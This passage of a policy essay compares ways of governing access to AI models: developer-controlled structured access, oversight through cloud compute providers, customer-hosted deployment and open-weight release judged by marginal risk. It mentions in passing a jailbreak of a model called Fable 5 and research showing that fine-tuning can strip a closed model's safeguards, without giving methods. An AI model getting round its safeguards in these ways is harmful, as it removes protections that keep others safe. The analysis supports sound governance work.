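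Developers also cannot take back information they have shared, and recipients can pass it on. On a service, the developer can block a user, change the rules or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic used this control to add a classifier to Claude Fable 5, but because of the same control, a single government order had earlier been enough to remove the model worldwide.

Shevlane himself raises the main objection to structured access, that it gives developers a great deal of power. They may have a commercial interest in their decisions about access, and may not have to account for them to anyone. Several developers' terms ban building competing models, which makes this a realistic concern.

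He replies that governments could regulate access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or that independent bodies could set the standards. He also argues that open release doesn't distribute the power that critics worry about, because people who download a model can use it as they like but have no say in how others use it. He adds that a community that wanted to set common rules for a model would find it harder once everyone had a copy.

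His third reply is that powerful people may benefit most from widely available AI. For example, an employer can use AI to watch its staff, who can't simply use it to watch their employer. A developer could even refuse to serve a government that wanted AI for political repression.

The second and third replies weaken the claim that openness equalises power, but only the first makes developers accountable. It depends on institutions that are still weak in the United States, where most oversight of developers is voluntary. It also assumes that a government will supervise developers without abusing its influence over them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows that a government can punish a developer for refusing to allow certain uses.

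Outside scrutiny is also difficult. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that some research on a model's inner workings requires the weights. Safety filters can make other studies impossible, such as simulations of human behaviour that includes abusive speech.

Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. Trusted researchers could get deeper access. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that a developer who admits only researchers in priority fields may exclude someone whose contribution nobody foresaw. The arrangement also leaves critics dependent on the company they study.

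Shevlane proposed a central hub for many developers' models, where experts would decide who could use which abilities. Cloud catalogues now offer many developers' models in one place, but the companies that run them profit from selling access, and each developer keeps its own use policy.

### Cloud control: compute providers as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments should regulate AI through compute providers, the companies that supply its computing power. Governments similarly require banks to look for money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. Few companies have enough machines to train the most capable models, and each usually serves several developers, so regulators would deal with only a few firms.

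Heim and colleagues give these providers four roles and assess how feasible each was in 2024.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect weights, data and machines | Good against opportunists, but not against persistent experts with ample resources |
| Record keeper | Record who uses how much computing power | High |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and whether they are training or running a large model | Probably feasible, but checking details requires access to the customer's code or data |
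| Enforcer | Limit or end access for customers who break the rules | High for a whole account, not yet possible for a particular model without seeing code or data |

Heim and colleagues designed their proposal for very large workloads. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which they used as a case study, required developers to report training runs using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer might try to avoid reporting by dividing the work among several providers. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. To hide a run of 10²⁷ operations, a developer would need more than ten providers, each staying below 10²⁶, and few companies have that much capacity.

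This is a good argument about training, but it has little bearing on everyday misuse. A fraudster who runs gpt-oss-20b on one rented processor uses far too little computing power to attract attention. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they say the four roles could help there too. Their proposal therefore fits self-deployed models better than managed endpoints.

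Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, deal with ready-made models that customers reach through a provider's API. A related conference poster, by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, in *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, lists the choices that a provider has to make when it monitors such a service:

- whether to examine only metadata, such as the number of requests, or their content as well;
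- whether to look for known traits of misuse or try to discover new ones;
- whether to study each customer separately or compare customers;
- how long to keep records.

It also asks how easily someone could circumvent the monitoring. AWS, Microsoft and Google have since answered these questions in different ways.

Cobbe and Singh, two of Javadi's co-authors, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service* (2021) that providers gain significant power because so many applications will depend on their models. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh add that responsibility is hard to assign when several companies each control part of a system. Each company can see only so far along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". For instance, when an office worker uses a model through Hyland's software, AWS may see the request without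 knowing who typed it.

Some object to cloud control on privacy grounds, because someone has to inspect customers' activity. American law doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to such inspection. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says in a commentary that the law generally gives companies enough flexibility to monitor their services when necessary.

Heim and colleagues reply that providers can do much of the checking with records they already keep for billing, such as how many processors a customer uses and for how long. For more detailed checks, they recommend research on confidential computing, which would let a customer prove facts about its work without revealing the data. Billing records can help a provider distinguish training from ordinary use, but they cannot show what a model is writing. Checking that requires giving up some of the customer privacy that makes the proposal attractive.

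Foreign customers also have reason to worry that a government may order a provider to hand over data. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the United States used its foreign-intelligence law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and companies to assist the country's intelligence work. Heim and colleagues recommend international agreements, partly because customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules.

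Some hosts also have a conflict of interest. If a cloud provider has invested in a developer, both gain from the developer's rapid progress and have a reason to file false reports. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on such partnerships.

Amazon's behaviour in June 2026 only partly fits this concern. It told the government about the Fable 5 jailbreak despite its investment in Anthropic. But Amazon also sells competing models, and a host in that position could have a reason to exaggerate a flaw. Whistleblowers can expose a hidden problem, but detecting exaggeration requires an independent expert who can repeat the test. Nvidia will face a similar conflict if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, where its competitors also publish models.

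The American rules behind the proposal have weakened since 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order, and the Commerce Department has not finalized its identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Researchers continue to develop the broader idea. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) propose focusing accountability on AI infrastructure and supply chains, with more attention to the outcomes of AI use. They also want to hold end users accountable, which is hard for cloud providers if they see only the customer.

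### Customer control

Supporters of customer control want the organisation that uses a model to decide where it runs, which version it uses and who sees the data. Kapoor and colleagues stress the benefit for health care and finance, where companies can run a model on their own machines without sending sensitive records to anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues add that local hosting guarantees continued access to the same version, so a scientist can repeat an experiment years later.

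A rented cloud machine provides only some of this independence. Solaiman and colleagues count running a model on either a rented cloud machine or a customer-owned one as self-hosting, but the cloud provider can still close the customer's account. A company that worries about decisions made in another country would need its own hardware, or at least a host outside that country's reach.

The main objection to giving customers control is that they may misuse the model themselves. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that someone can run a model locally, adapt it and produce harmful material without anyone monitoring it. Even an honest customer may fail to keep others out, as the thefts of cloud credentials and the attacks on unprotected servers show.

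Supporters of customer control can reply that customers know their own business best and have good reason to stop thieves. This answers the objection about theft but not the one about customers who misuse the model themselves. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offer a compromise in which eligible customers keep the stored conversations and the service's live classifiers remain in place.

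The argument for customer control is strongest for organisations that someone else already supervises. A financial regulator, for example, can inspect a bank's records and punish it for misconduct, whereas an anonymous person with a powerful computer has no such supervisor.

### Open distribution and marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues defend open-weight models by comparing their benefits and risks with those of the alternatives. They identify five differences from closed models: more people can get open-weight models, users can change them more freely and run them on their own machines, and developers cannot recall them or easily monitor their use.

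Letting users change a model has both benefits and risks, because the developer no longer decides alone what it may say. Users can adapt the model to a language the developer neglected, but they can also remove its refusals. Having a variety of models may also make society more resilient. If thousands of applications depend on one model, a single flaw can affect them all, as happened with the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors.

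Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits are limited, since published weights do not reveal the training data and are unlikely to reduce the dominance of a few chip and cloud companies. Some of the 25 authors worked for Hugging Face, GitHub or Meta, which distribute open models and may benefit from their popularity.

To judge the dangers, the paper uses marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. A full assessment has six steps:

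1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six did not establish an added risk on their own, not that the studies were wrong.

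In their two worked examples, the researchers judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake sexual images of real people. Attackers had long used automated tools to find flaws, and defenders could use the same tools to fix them first. The researchers also knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. People could already make fake sexual images with photo editors, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, and there were already real victims. Many of these models could run on an iPhone, so the researchers saw more promise in acting against specialised models and the platforms that spread the images.

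The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024. Models have improved so much since then that this conclusion is no longer a reliable guide to the risk of publishing the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5.

The method is still useful, including to developers who keep their weights private. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it argued that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get from other models.

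Critics of open release object that a developer cannot undo it if the model proves dangerous. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the risks and benefits of open release, along with other ways to achieve its aims. Kapoor and colleagues cite the paper as a source on possible misuse in disinformation, email scams and attacks on critical infrastructure. They accept that their own framework cannot account for unforeseen dangers. It also offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

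Small increases in risk can also accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. If each new open model increases the risk by 2% compared with what was available before, the risk doubles after 35 releases (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2). Yet every model looked acceptable when its developer compared it with the previous one.

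The report recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. It also offers supporters of open release the reply that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. If companies fix software flaws faster, for example, a model that finds those flaws is less useful to attackers. This holds only if defences improve in time, and victims of fake sexual images have had little protection so far.

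Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards if its developer offers fine-tuning as a service. A developer that publishes a model's weights may still be able to arrange some monitoring with a host such as Bedrock when customers use the model there.

### Cost and skill as limits on access

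People need more than permission to use a model. *Beyond Release*, which shares three authors with the marginal-risk paper, examines three further conditions. Resourcing is the machines and money a user needs, technical usability is the software and skill, and utility is whether the model does what the user wants, for instance in the right language.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much a user's resources matter. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the longest permitted prompt needs about 123 gigabytes more. An Nvidia H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Solaiman and colleagues calculate that a user needs 12 of them. At early 2025 prices of about $25,000 each, they cost about $300,000, excluding servers, electricity and staff.

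At that time, a hosting company charged $16 per million tokens generated by the same model. Ignoring the charge for prompts, a customer would have had to generate almost 19 billion tokens, or about 19 million reports of 1,000 tokens each, before spending as much as the processors cost. Most people could lawfully download the model but would still have used a host, which could then monitor them or cut them off.

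Small models, such as the version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model with 8 billion weights, can run on a personal computer, so hardware prices and hosts' decisions keep few people from using them. When a small model becomes good enough for a task, such as writing convincing scam messages, cloud providers lose much of their control over the use of models for that task.

Easy software also widens access. Someone who could not set up a model alone may manage with a chat page or a ready-made notebook. Solaiman and colleagues point out that this helps people who can't program, including both subject experts and criminals. Better language support likewise brings useful models to more people, including attackers in regions where companies spend less on monitoring.

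Few people can afford to run a very large model, so publishing its weights distributes less power than supporters of open models may hope. It may also create less immediate danger than critics fear. But the weights stay available while hardware gets cheaper and programmers find ways to compress them, so a release that is harmless at first may become harmful later.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people could recover from the harm a model causes. If a model writes scam emails, banks can refund customers and improve their fraud checks, so society can learn from some of these mistakes. It would not have that chance if a model helped someone cause a pandemic. People who mainly expect recoverable harm have more reason to favour open release, while the risk of irrecoverable harm supports Shevlane's argument for withholding the weights.

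People also disagree about whom to distrust. Kapoor and colleagues worry about developers who decide alone how models may behave. Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to check developers, and governments to check the cloud companies. A European company that lost access to Fable 5 may worry more about the American government than about developers or cloud companies. None of these fears is unreasonable, but giving control to one party protects against some of them while making others worse.

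The case for developer or cloud control also depends on someone being able to recognise misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that this is difficult in cybersecurity, because an attacker and a defender may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program. If their prompts look alike, the provider learns more from checking who they are than from reading the prompts. Anthropic took this approach with its Mythos models, though checking users would be much harder with a public product.

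The value of control also depends on whether people can switch to an equally capable model elsewhere. If a host identifies and cuts off half of the people who misuse its model, but nine in ten of those continue with an equally capable open-weight model, the host has stopped only 5% of the people who misused its model. Without such an alternative, it would have stopped 50%. Developer control is therefore most useful for the most capable models and becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up. Until then, it gives defenders time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that people will be able to find with the next open-weight model.
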